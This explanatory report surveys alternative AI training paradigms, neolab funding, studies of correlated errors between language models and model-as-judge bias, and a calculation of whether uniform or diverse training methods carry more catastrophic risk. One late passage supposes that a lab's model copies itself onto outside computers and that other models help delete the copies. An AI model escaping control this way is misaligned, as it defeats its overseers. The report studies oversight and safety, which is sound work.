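Stellar Moments presents Tworek as someone with no product to sell. But that same week, Rzeczpospolita's *Polski naukowiec z OpenAI chce zbudować własne imperium. Miliard dolarów na start* (2026) reported that his new company, Core Automation, was seeking $500 million to $1 billion. Citing Wired, it also reported that he had struggled to get resources for his projects at OpenAI and had disagreed with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI may have been hostile to exploration, or its managers may have preferred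 someone else's idea.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI who now heads Safe Superintelligence (SSI), gives a different explanation. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that scaling, the practice of improving models with more data and computing power, had led everyone to "do the same thing". He said the result was "more companies than ideas". Companies loved scaling, he said, because it was a low-risk way to invest. An Apple scientist made the same point to Koch and Peterson.

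Sutskever argued that testing a new idea doesn't take the largest computers. AlexNet used two graphics chips, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. He guessed that those 64 would equal about two of today's chips. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard only after people had validated it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. A small team can therefore discover a method but may need far more computing power to persuade an industry to adopt it.

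SSI's prospects depend on this argument. The company had raised $3 billion in total, while Patel cited public estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that bigger labs use much of their computing power to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. He also declined to explain his own ideas about how models could learn as well as people do, because companies no longer discuss all such ideas freely. This secrecy weakens his remark about companies and ideas, since outsiders can't count the ideas that companies like SSI don't share.

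Llion Jones, who wrote the transformer paper with seven colleagues, puts more blame on investors and rivalry among researchers. At the TED AI conference in San Francisco, he said that anyone doing standard AI research has to assume that three or four other groups are doing something very similar, according to VentureBeat. Researchers who fear being scooped rush their papers and choose safe projects. The transformer grew out of conversations over lunch at Google, where managers didn't pressure the team to work on a particular project or publish a set number of papers. This is only one success, though, and people rarely give talks about teams that had similar freedom and found nothing.

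Jones is a co-founder of Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that uses research freedom to attract staff. As an example of what that freedom can produce, he cites Sakana's Continuous Thought Machine, a neural network that borrows the idea of synchronised activity from the brain. The employee who proposed it thought earlier employers would have called it a waste of time, but Jones allowed a week to explore it. In MUIP's *Beyond the Transformer* (2026), Jones says the network's confidence estimates turned out to be unusually accurate. When it assigned an 80% probability that a picture showed a cat, it was right 80% of the time. The result is promising for a small experiment, but it doesn't show that the method could compete with a large transformer.

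Jones also said that the transformer is so "powerful and flexible" that it "stopped us from looking for better". This suggests that versatility can narrow research even without investors or rivals, because people stop looking for specialised tools once a general one is good enough. Jones says he hasn't turned against the transformer. He suggests that companies give a small number of teams 5 to 10% freedom to do research without pressure.

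These researchers' agreement that the labs do much the same thing is credible but not fully independent, since Tworek worked under Sutskever at OpenAI and cited his views in the Core Memory interview. They also disagree about the cause. Customers who switch easily, investors who want quick returns and rivals who publish first all put competitive pressure on labs, but the predictable returns from scaling would appeal to a monopoly too.

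### Would the labs switch if scaling stopped?

Scott Alexander agrees that the labs neglect new paradigms, but he thinks this would delay progress only briefly. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he argues that labs won't risk a new paradigm while extra computing power still improves language models. If those improvements stopped, he expects "a few months of confusion" while the labs tried the proposals they already had, and then renewed progress.

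He also estimates how long the next paradigm will take to arrive. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. If *a* is the number of years since the last comparable advance, one form of the rule gives:

```
chance of waiting longer than t years = a / (a + t)

since the transformer, a = 9
  within 9 years:     50%
  within 3 years:     25%
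  within 6 months:    about 5%

since modern deep learning, a = 16
  within 16 years:    50%
  within 5.3 years:   25%
```

Alexander uses the 25% figures to argue that even people who think a new paradigm is necessary should take seriously the chance that it comes soon. The 5% figure fits badly with his few months of confusion. He treats the rule as an upper limit on the wait, because the number of AI researchers is growing and AI systems may soon help them. A halt in scaling would also make labs search harder. And if the right proposal already exists, nobody has to invent it, so what matters is how long it needs to mature. Earlier methods took very different times:

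| Method | Starting point | Later milestone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep networks for images | Design of 1989 | AlexNet wins in 2012 | 23 years |
| Transformer | Paper of 2017 | ChatGPT in 2022 | 5 years |
| Text diffusion | Matches ordinary models at small scale in 2024 | No public frontier-scale model by late 2026 | More than 2 years |
| Reasoning training | o1-preview in September 2024 | Sixth lab releases a reasoning model in February 2025 | 165 days |

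Only reasoning training, which labs could add to existing models, spread within months. Alexander argues that most of the transformer's five years were spent on scaling up, which labs wouldn't have to repeat. His argument is reasonable for a method that runs well on existing chips, but less convincing for one that needs different hardware or has problems that appear only at large scale, as MiniMax found with more efficient forms of attention. His estimate of a few months is plausible for a change that builds on existing models, but optimistic for one that replaces pretraining.

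Many researchers doubt that current methods will lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence. But a respondent could answer "unlikely" and still believe that the labs are right to use current methods for now. Academics who work on other approaches may also have been more likely to reply.

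### What the new companies want to change

If scaling did stop, the alternative training methods available would depend on who had paid to develop them. Much of that money now comes from investors in "neolabs", start-ups that prioritize research over products. Some developers, such as the nonprofit LawZero, chose an unusual method for safety reasons, but most neolabs promise more capable AI or lower costs.

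Paris-based AMI Labs, founded by Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun thinks language models handle sequences of symbols well but will never reach real intelligence, and that a child learns more by watching the world than a chatbot learns from text. AMI is building "world models", which LeCun says let an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (ABC News, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*, 2026). A robot with such a model could predict where several possible pushes would move a cup, then choose one that kept it on the table. Learning this would require different data and a different training objective from those used for language models, though LeCun's approach still uses neural networks. In October 2026, Ámbito's *Neolabs*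 described AMI as focusing on new architectures before any commercial launch.

World Labs in San Francisco also builds world models, but its founder, Fei-Fei Li, emphasizes space more. She wants a model to learn how light falls on a surface or how a garden looks from an angle no camera has captured. The company has released Marble, a tool that generates three-dimensional scenes. Li calls "world model" one of the most overloaded terms in AI, and two companies that use it may not share a training paradigm.

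Flapping Airplanes wants models to learn from far less data. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* reports the company's estimate that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. To close that gap, the company is considering new loss functions, the formulas that measure how wrong a prediction is. It may also replace gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce the error. Nearly all modern neural networks depend on it, so replacing it would be a bigger change than adopting text diffusion or linear attention.

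Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million in January 2026 and another $1 billion in October. Its valuation in October was $6 billion, four times the January figure, according to *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its best-known technical work so far is a "megakernel", which UA.News' *Flapping Airplanes raises $1B at $6B valuation* describes as software that lets a graphics chip train a model, answer requests and even run video games within one program, so that the chip is idle less often. This could make training cheaper, perhaps for transformers too, but it is not evidence that a model can learn from less data.

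Tworek's Core Automation aims to build models that need a hundredth as much data and keep learning after release. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* adds that the company is working on learning algorithms beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and on architectures meant to scale better than transformers. Sacra's *Core Automation* puts its first funding round at $100 million, much less than the sum newspapers mentioned in January, and reports early talks in May about another $300 million to $500 million. The company has mainly made public plans rather than results.

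SSI has disclosed even less about its method. Sutskever says current models are far worse than people at generalising, or applying what they have learned to new situations, and he imagines a system that learns different jobs as it does them. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put SSI's total funding at $7 billion in August, before the company had shown a product. In October, Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cited The Economist's figure of $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia. If SSI's first product is a language model, as Globes expected, it may be closer to the dominant paradigm than Sutskever's talk of a new age of research implies.

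### How much of the money supports new paradigms

Estimates of total investment in neolabs vary by a factor of four:

| Who counted | Neolabs | Money raised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 29, founded over two years | $23 billion | $0.79 billion |
| Radical Ventures | More than 40, over three years | $40 billion | Just under $1 billion |
| Leonis Capital | 119, since 2024 | $94.3 billion | $0.79 billion |

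The Economist's count comes from Singh, and the venture capital firm Radical Ventures published its own in *The Rise of the NeoLab*. The figures from Leonis Capital, also a venture capital firm, appear in 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese translation of Leonis's report. The averages per company are similar, so the totals differ mostly because the lists include different numbers of companies. Leonis includes companies working on robotics and AI for science as well as those building new kinds of general model.

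Even the smallest total is a poor measure of investment in new paradigms, because a neolab doesn't have to be working on one. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised $2 billion. Its first product, according to Fortune (2026), helps researchers and developers adapt existing open language models. Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion for AI agents that propose and run experiments. Inc. Russia reports that the agents have completed more than 5,000 automated cycles of improvement. They might discover a new paradigm, but automating research isn't itself a new paradigm.

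Noeri, founded by two Stanford professors, raised $110 million, betting that companies will want many specialised models that improve as they are used. It promises to work with customers' existing closed and open models, so its products could become highly specialised without any change to how those models were pretrained. Ineffable Intelligence is more likely to produce a new paradigm. Its founder, David Silver, specialises in reinforcement learning, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest seed round.

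These sums are small next to the spending of established companies. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. AMI's round was about 0.14% of that, but the two figures measure different things. AMI sold shares once to pay for several years of salaries and computing, while the four companies' figure covers one year and includes data centres that serve millions of customers. The estimate of OpenAI's spending on experiments is a closer comparison:

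```
AMI's round / four companies' capital spending
  1.03 / 725 ≈ 0.14%

AMI's round spread over three years / OpenAI's yearly experiments
  (1.03 / 3) / 5.5 ≈ 6%
```

The three years are an assumption, and OpenAI's spending has probably grown since Patel cited the estimate in 2025. Still, the second calculation makes AMI look about 40 times larger than the first. A company that had 6% of a leading lab's experimental budget and spent it all on one alternative could learn a good deal about whether that alternative works, though it couldn't afford to match a frontier training run.

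### Is competition widening the field?

Competition among the large labs may leave room for other training methods, because when they all train models the same way, an investor who wants something different has to look elsewhere. In *Better Wings*, GV, one of Flapping Airplanes' first backers, calls its investment an "anti-consensus bet" and argues that the industry concentrates too heavily on scale. TechCentral.ie's *Top researchers leave tech giants to launch their own start-ups* (2026) also reports that competition between the leading labs has created openings for smaller companies. Tworek couldn't get the resources he wanted at OpenAI, so he left and found other backers, which shows that a method can survive rejection by a frontier lab.

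But these companies have so far survived without having to prove their methods to customers. The Leonis report compares pricing a neolab to an auction for researchers who leave large companies, in which investors' enthusiasm in one round helps to justify a higher price in the next. Biotechnology companies also spend years on research before they sell anything, but clinical trials give their investors fixed points at which a drug can fail. AI research has no equivalent. A second round of funding shows that investors still believe in the team, but it is weak evidence that the team's method works.

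Funding for the neolabs also depends on the success of the paradigm they hope to replace. Radical Ventures cites OpenAI and Anthropic as proof that a start-up can reach the frontier, and Leonis argues that investors tolerate the risk because a breakthrough in AI can reach paying customers within months. If scaling stopped and the large labs' revenue disappointed, investors might withdraw from the alternatives too, just when Alexander expects the labs to need them.

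Some of the money comes from companies that already profit from the current paradigm. GV is the venture capital arm of Google's parent, Alphabet, which also invested in Discovery Loop. Alphabet can benefit from a new method through its shares in a neolab without taking Gemini off the transformer, so it gives up less by exploring than a lab in the simple dilemma would. Nvidia has backed SSI, Flapping Airplanes, Core Automation and Noeri. It can profit from almost any method that runs on its chips, but it has little reason to fund one that would make them unnecessary. Investment may therefore increase the variety of algorithms while leaving the hardware much the same.

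Investors move even faster once a product exists. TypeSafe AI released a model called Jev on 15 September 2026. By 9 October the company had raised $870 million, according to Infobae's *Una startup de IA que ni cumple un mes alcanzó una valuación* (2026). Jev uses a transformer, but instead of text it outputs probabilities that other software can act on. TypeSafe claims this is faster and uses far fewer tokens than an ordinary language model. If customers keep buying Jev, competition will have rewarded a locally efficient product, though one built on the dominant architecture. Evidence of demand is weak so far. TypeSafe says a third of Fortune 500 companies use Jev but hasn't named them.

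Jev and Thinking Machines' first product both stay close to existing methods, while Flapping Airplanes and AMI, which want to change more, have nothing on sale. Unusual methods may take longer to develop. Companies may also move towards standard methods once they need revenue, and their researchers can return to the large labs, as several did when they left Thinking Machines for OpenAI in January 2026. There will be better evidence once investors start asking the neolabs for sales. If AMI is still training world models then, and Core Automation is still working on alternatives to the transformer, competition will have widened the range of training methods, which the funding rounds alone can't establish.

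## How alike the models of competing labs are

Models trained in different ways might make different mistakes, which is one reason to want a wider range of training methods. Developers already use language models to grade other models' answers and to label training data. A second model is a useful check only if it gets right some of what the first gets wrong. If two models each miss 10% of the faults in a program, using both might catch every fault, or it might catch no more than one model would alone. The result depends on how correlated their errors are, meaning how often both models make mistakes on the same questions compared with what chance would predict.

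### When everyone adopts the same tool

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing a tool can do harm even when the tool is better than what it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm's ranking, which is the same for both firms. The firms then choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked applicant who is still available.

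Suppose there are three applicants and only the best is worth anything to a firm. Rankings contain random errors, and each pair of applicants in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.60 for a firm's own ranking and 0.55 for the algorithm's. A firm's own ranking then puts the best applicant first 51% of the time, and the algorithm's 54%. The table gives each firm's chance of hiring the best applicant, with Firm 1's first.

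| | Firm 2 ranks for itself | Firm 2 uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 ranks for itself** | 42.0%, 42.0% | 41.0%, 44.1% |
| **Firm 1 uses the algorithm** | 44.1%, 41.0% | 41.8%, 41.8% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it, and both end up slightly worse off than if neither had. The exploration dilemma in section 2 has the same structure. When the firms share a list, the second to choose takes the next name on it, so neither will hire the best applicant if the algorithm ranked that person last. If the firms judged separately, the second could notice someone the first overlooked.

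In this example, the chance that either firm hires the best applicant falls only slightly, from 84.0% to 83.7%. A more accurate algorithm, with a factor of 0.50 instead of 0.55, would remove this loss. It would put the best applicant first 57% of the time and raise that chance to 85.7%.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also found mostly small losses in the cases they calculated. In one, three firms each get a value of about 0.551 with a shared algorithm and 0.552 without it, and in another the total loss is about 4%. They can construct cases with much larger losses, but they also describe a standard model of ranking in which sharing makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare.

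The theorem assumes that firms using the algorithm get identical rankings. Competing labs sell separate models, so the result applies to them only to the extent that their models make the same mistakes.

### How often two wrong models agree

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how alike models are using answers from two public leaderboards. One is run by the model-sharing company Hugging Face and covers open models, and the other, Stanford's HELM, includes many closed ones. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

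| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected if models picked wrong answers at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Extra agreement if the same company made both | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Extra agreement if both have the same base architecture | 7.6 points | No data |
| Extra agreement if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

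The last three rows come from a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. On HELM, accuracy matters far more to how alike two models are than which company made them. More accurate models from different companies are therefore worse checks on each other than readers might expect from their separate brands.

Models with the same base architecture may be alike partly because they also share pretraining data or even weights, since many open models are adaptations of another developer's model. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

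Some of the agreement among accurate models may also come from faulty answer keys. If a key marks the right answer as wrong, good models will appear to share a mistake. Suppose 200 of 10,000 questions have a faulty key and a model answers all 200 correctly. Those questions make up 5% of its apparent errors if it scores 60% and 20% if it scores 90%. This could explain part of the rise in agreement with accuracy, even if the models' real mistakes were no more alike.

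To test a more practical task, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions and compared a sample of the ratings with their own. The models' departures from the human ratings were strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.)

The researchers then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, but when 20 firms used 20 different models, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so a perfect evaluator would also have rejected them.

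In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Firms hired the best people when they used the latest models from five companies, even though those models were more alike than randomly chosen ones, which shows that accuracy can matter more than diversity. Giving every firm the same randomly chosen model led to the worst hires of any arrangement that used language models, which fits Kleinberg and Raghavan's concern about a single shared tool.

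### When one model judges another

Developers often ask a language model to grade answers because people are slow and expensive. A judge that shares another model's false belief will mark the resulting mistake as correct. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this with a similarity score called CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. With invented figures, and treating each model as certain of its answer, the calculation is:

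```
two models, each 80% accurate, with four options per question

expected agreement = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.653
observed agreement = 0.750

CAPA = (0.750 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.28
```

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models with nearly the same probabilities still count as similar even if their top answers differ.

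Nine models judged answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Models more similar to the judge also tended to be more accurate, which explains part of the correlation. When the researchers held accuracy constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

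This can distort a ranking enough to reverse it. In one comparison, a large Qwen model judged a much smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model to be right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Using a judge from another company doesn't fully solve the problem, because the preference extended to similar models outside the judge's own family. Kim and colleagues found a related bias when they used one model's answers as the answer key. This method overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones, because correct answers were marked wrong when they differed from the judge's own.

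Similarity also matters when one model trains another. In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels, which some researchers see as a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Goel and colleagues tested this on 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The stronger model's average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, and it improved most on tasks where its mistakes had differed from the weaker model's. The link between differing mistakes and improvement was weaker but still present after the researchers adjusted for the accuracy gap between the two models. The stronger model had apparently learned information it had lacked from the weaker model's labels.

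In the last part of the study, the researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. If this continues, models will become less useful for checking each other just as people find it harder to check them. But the evidence is a correlation, and proving that similarity causes the failures would require making models less alike without making them less capable, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem.

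### Open-ended answers and forecasts

Multiple-choice tests give models few ways to differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) looked instead at open-ended requests and concluded that language models give strikingly similar responses. In its best-known example, the models' responses to "Write a metaphor involving time" supposedly fell into just two clusters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the result in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that the responses didn't form two clusters. They also objected that the original study compared responses to the same prompt with responses to unrelated prompts. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a soup recipe, whoever writes them. Much of the measured similarity came from answering the same prompt, although some effect remained. The original study had concluded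 that developers would need to change how they train models. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real, but they reliably got more varied responses by changing the prompt.

Forecasting is another test, because models can't look up the answer to a question about the future. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The events had already happened, but the prompts didn't include the outcomes. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

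If all three models make errors of similar size, that correlation means a user gains little by averaging their forecasts:

```
effective number of independent forecasters = 3 / (1 + 2 × correlation)

three models, correlation 0.77:    3 / 2.54 ≈ 1.2
three people, correlation 0.20:    3 / 1.40 ≈ 2.1
```

The figure for people is the middle of the 0.1 to 0.3 range that Spiro takes from earlier research. Those studies didn't use the same questions, which weakens the comparison because some of the correlation comes from the events themselves. If two forecasters correctly give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, both will be off by half in the same direction however it lands, so their errors are perfectly correlated even though neither made a mistake. The 0.77 therefore includes both shared misjudgements and shared errors caused by unpredictable events.

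The models' average bias is better evidence of a shared fault. All three overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points. An error of that size in the same direction over hundreds of questions is unlikely to be bad luck.

### How the baseline changes the result

The coin toss is an example of a wider problem. Whether models agree too much depends on how much they should agree, and the choice of that baseline affects every measurement above. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) tested this in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* by reanalysing data from the same two leaderboards. Garg also worked on the résumé study, and Raghavan helped develop the original hiring model, so the criticism comes partly from people who had earlier raised concerns about monoculture.

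The main change was to account for how hard each question is. Suppose two models each get 90% of the easy half of a test right and 50% of the hard half, so both are 70% accurate overall, and nothing else links their answers.

```
both wrong, judging by overall accuracy:   0.3 × 0.3                       =  9%
both wrong, allowing for difficulty:       (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2     = 13%
```

The models are wrong together four percentage points more often than the 9% their overall accuracy would predict, but only because the same questions are hard for them. Someone who knew only the overall accuracy would take the difference as evidence of similarity.

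Tempting wrong answers can have the same effect on Kim and colleagues' measure. If models that answer wrongly choose one incorrect option 80% of the time and the other two 10% of the time each, two independent models that are both wrong will agree 66% of the time, which is higher than the 60% measured on HELM. Jo and colleagues allowed for this by giving each answer option its own difficulty.

Once they did so, the apparent correlations shrank substantially on both leaderboards, and some became slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had also checked for difficulty and found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions than on easier ones. But they hadn't built difficulty into the baseline, so their check doesn't settle the disagreement.

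A baseline that adjusts for question difficulty can also hide real similarity, because researchers have to infer difficulty from the models' own failures. If every model in the sample shares a blind spot, researchers will classify the affected questions as hard and miss the similarity. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, those models appeared uncorrelated, although they probably share much of their design and data. The correlation emerged as the researchers added other companies' models.

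For HELM, the researchers couldn't tell whether the models were independent or so alike that the method failed. For Hugging Face, they concluded that some monoculture exists. The models formed two groups that seemed to depend on who had made them and how, and that did not match their accuracy or their strengths in particular subjects.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a baseline with enough hidden factors can explain any pattern of agreement, so statistics alone can't identify the right baseline. They advise researchers to choose one based on a theory of what agreement should count as expected, then test whether other reasonable baselines give the same result.

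The appropriate baseline depends partly on what someone wants to know. A company using one model to check another doesn't need to know why they fail together. If both miss the hard cases, the second is a poor check on those cases, even if the models' errors are independent once difficulty is taken into account. Someone deciding whether to pay for a new training paradigm does need to know the reason, because a new paradigm won't help with questions that are hard for every possible method but might help with those that are hard only for today's models.

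### How far shared data could explain it

Competing labs' models may make similar mistakes because the labs use similar training methods or because they train on much of the same data, such as the web dataset Common Crawl. If the shared data cause the mistakes, changing the architecture might do little to reduce them.

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) studied mathematically whether a developer with only one dataset could produce several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. They found that this depends on where the errors come from.

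Some errors come from chance in training, such as the random numbers that set a network's starting weights, and training again with different random numbers can remove them. If each run independently has a 10% chance of getting a particular case wrong, the chance that five runs all get it wrong is one in 100,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that a certain class of learning methods achieves this kind of rapid reduction from a single dataset.

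Other errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose one loan applicant in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group that deserves credit, and the training data contain no example of anyone in it. Every model may then reject such applicants, because nothing in the data distinguishes them from people who should be refused. The chance of such a gap depends on the size of the sample:

| Size of the shared dataset | Chance that it contains nobody from the group |
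|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 2,000 | 13.5% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% |

Training more models on the same 1,000 examples doesn't change the 36.8%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case this limit applies to any sufficiently accurate learning method, so replacing the method wouldn't help either. The proof assumes that the missing cases could follow any pattern. In practice, a method with the right built-in assumptions might guess better about those cases, as a person who understands lending might.

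The proof also concerns simple yes-or-no decisions based on correctly labelled examples. Frontier labs have trillions of words of text, but many of the statements in it are false, and a popular misconception doesn't disappear when a lab collects more of the same kind of text. For language models, shared false information may matter as much as missing information.

Spiro offers some evidence that models pick up human errors. He sorted the Metaculus questions into five topics and compared the models' average bias in each topic with that of the site's users. For questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, the two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.87. The users couldn't have learned their biases from ChatGPT, so he suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training data. But five topics are very few, and the result just misses the usual standard of statistical significance.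 A run of surprising events in one topic would also make people and models err in the same direction.

Feedback during training is another possible cause of similarity. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose with accuracy more strongly among models further trained to follow instructions. If labs reward similar answers at that stage, they could make their models more alike even if the pretraining data differed. Spiro lists shared data, training on human preferences and similar architecture as possible causes but doesn't separate their effects.

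### Whether a different paradigm would make different mistakes

Most of these studies compare models from different companies, not different training paradigms. Their results can show that buying from several companies gives limited protection, but not that models from several paradigms would be equally alike.

In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models on Hugging Face of average accuracy, from different companies and with different base architectures, still gave the same wrong answer about 40% of the time. This is only a few points below the overall average and more than three times the 12.7% expected from random choice. But models counted as having different base architectures can both be transformers from different model families, so the result suggests only that changing the design within the dominant paradigm makes little difference.

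Mamba, a state-space model discussed in section 4, is a better test. Goel and colleagues included this kind of architecture in a preliminary analysis and concluded that changing to it may not be enough to make models more diverse. This fits the explanation that shared data causes the similarity, because Mamba language models are usually still trained to predict the next token of web text, so the objective and most of the data stay the same.

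In one experiment, Jo and colleagues varied the learning method much more. They trained 57 small models on the same data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and the others were neural networks and logistic regressions.

When the researchers analysed only the random forests, the forests' errors seemed unrelated. The forests' similarity to each other became visible as the researchers added the other methods and, finally, 25 artificial models that were right or wrong at random. Since all the real models had the same data, this suggests that the learning method can produce its own pattern of mistakes. However, the artificial models may have contributed to the effect, and a table of facts about people's incomes is very different from the text used to train chatbots.

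To separate the effects of method and data, researchers could train four language models of similar accuracy:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Transformer that predicts the next token** | Model A | Model B |
| **Text diffusion model** | Model C | Model D |

If A and C share many more mistakes than A and B do, the data matter more than the method. If A and B share more, the method matters more, and a new paradigm would be a better source of independent checks. The researchers would have to train the diffusion models from scratch, because one converted from A would start with A's mistakes. They would also have to train each model several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

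The two datasets would also need to differ in content, because two random samples of the same web pages would contain most of the same misconceptions. The comparison could be more informative if the labs trained on different languages, private records or measurements from the physical world.

A neolab of the kind described in section 5 that replaces the transformer but trains on the usual web text might produce a cheaper model that makes the same mistakes as existing ones. AMI's world models should differ more, because their data and training objective are also different. But the methods most likely to make different mistakes may be too specialised to check much of what language models do. A model that predicts how a cup will move, for example, may be unable to check a legal argument or a computer program.

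## Arguments for and against diversity as a safeguard

Models that make different mistakes are more useful for checking each other, which is a reason to train them differently. But if a single mistake could cause a catastrophe, greater variety also creates more ways for such a mistake to happen. The AI safety researcher Cleo Nardo makes this argument most directly and considers it fortunate that the labs build AI in much the same way.

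### Fewer ways to fail

If four labs all use one method, the danger depends on whether that method is safe enough. If they use four methods, any of the four could turn out to be the dangerous one. Suppose each lab has a 10% chance of a catastrophic failure, and one failure anywhere is enough to cause the catastrophe:

```
four labs that fail together or not at all:    10%
four labs that fail independently:             1 − 0.9⁴ = 34.4%
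```

Each of the four labs is equally likely to fail whether they share a training method or use different ones, and the average number of failures is 0.4 either way. The only difference is that labs sharing a method all fail together or not at all. That is an advantage if the first failure does the worst possible damage, because the other three then add nothing.

By this reasoning, a lab adds risk only if its method differs from the others'. If the existing risk is 10%, an independent 10% risk raises the total to 19%. Although Google DeepMind seemed to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic, Nardo was more worried about it because its research was less like everyone else's. Nardo also worried about xAI, which Elon Musk's announcement implied would build an AI for science and mathematics, until the company made a chatbot instead. Nardo counts secrecy as a drawback because labs that can't read each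 other's research may develop different methods.

Real labs fall somewhere between the two lines of the calculation. If their failures were equally likely to be fully shared or fully independent, the total risk would be about 22%. Section 6 described correlated errors in exam answers, job screening and forecasts, but nobody knows whether catastrophic failures would be as strongly correlated.

Nardo also argues that uniformity helps safety researchers because they have only one kind of system to study. Many of them work on mechanistic interpretability, which means studying a model's internal numbers to learn how it produces its answers. They would make slower progress if half the labs used recurrent networks, and slower still if some went back to hand-written rules.

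### How many failures a catastrophe requires

Nardo's first argument depends on one failure being enough. If the systems that still work can stop the one that has failed, the comparison changes completely:

| Failures needed for a catastrophe | Risk if the labs fail together | Risk if they fail independently |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 10% | 34.4% |
| 2 of 4 | 10% | 5.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 4 of 4 | 10% | 0.01% |

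Diversity is the more dangerous option only in the top row. The other rows might apply if, for example, one lab's model began copying itself onto outside computers and the other labs' models helped people find and delete the copies. That defence would fail if all four models had the same fault.

Nobody knows which row is right. Suppose there is a probability *q* that even a single failure is uncontainable, and that otherwise a catastrophe requires all four labs to fail:

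```
independent failures:   q × 34.39% + (1 − q) × 0.01%
shared failures:        10%

equal when q = (10 − 0.01) / (34.39 − 0.01) ≈ 0.29
```

With four labs, diversity reduces the risk only if *q*, the probability that the first serious failure will be uncontainable, is below about 0.29. Someone who puts *q* at one in three should therefore prefer uniformity, even though they expect containment to work in most cases. With ten labs, the threshold falls to about 0.15 because there are more chances for the first failure.

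The value of *q* probably rises as AI becomes more capable. People can withdraw a faulty chatbot, but they may be unable to recall an engineered virus that an AI helped someone release. The same amount of diversity could therefore be protective now and dangerous later.

### Testing methods before relying on one

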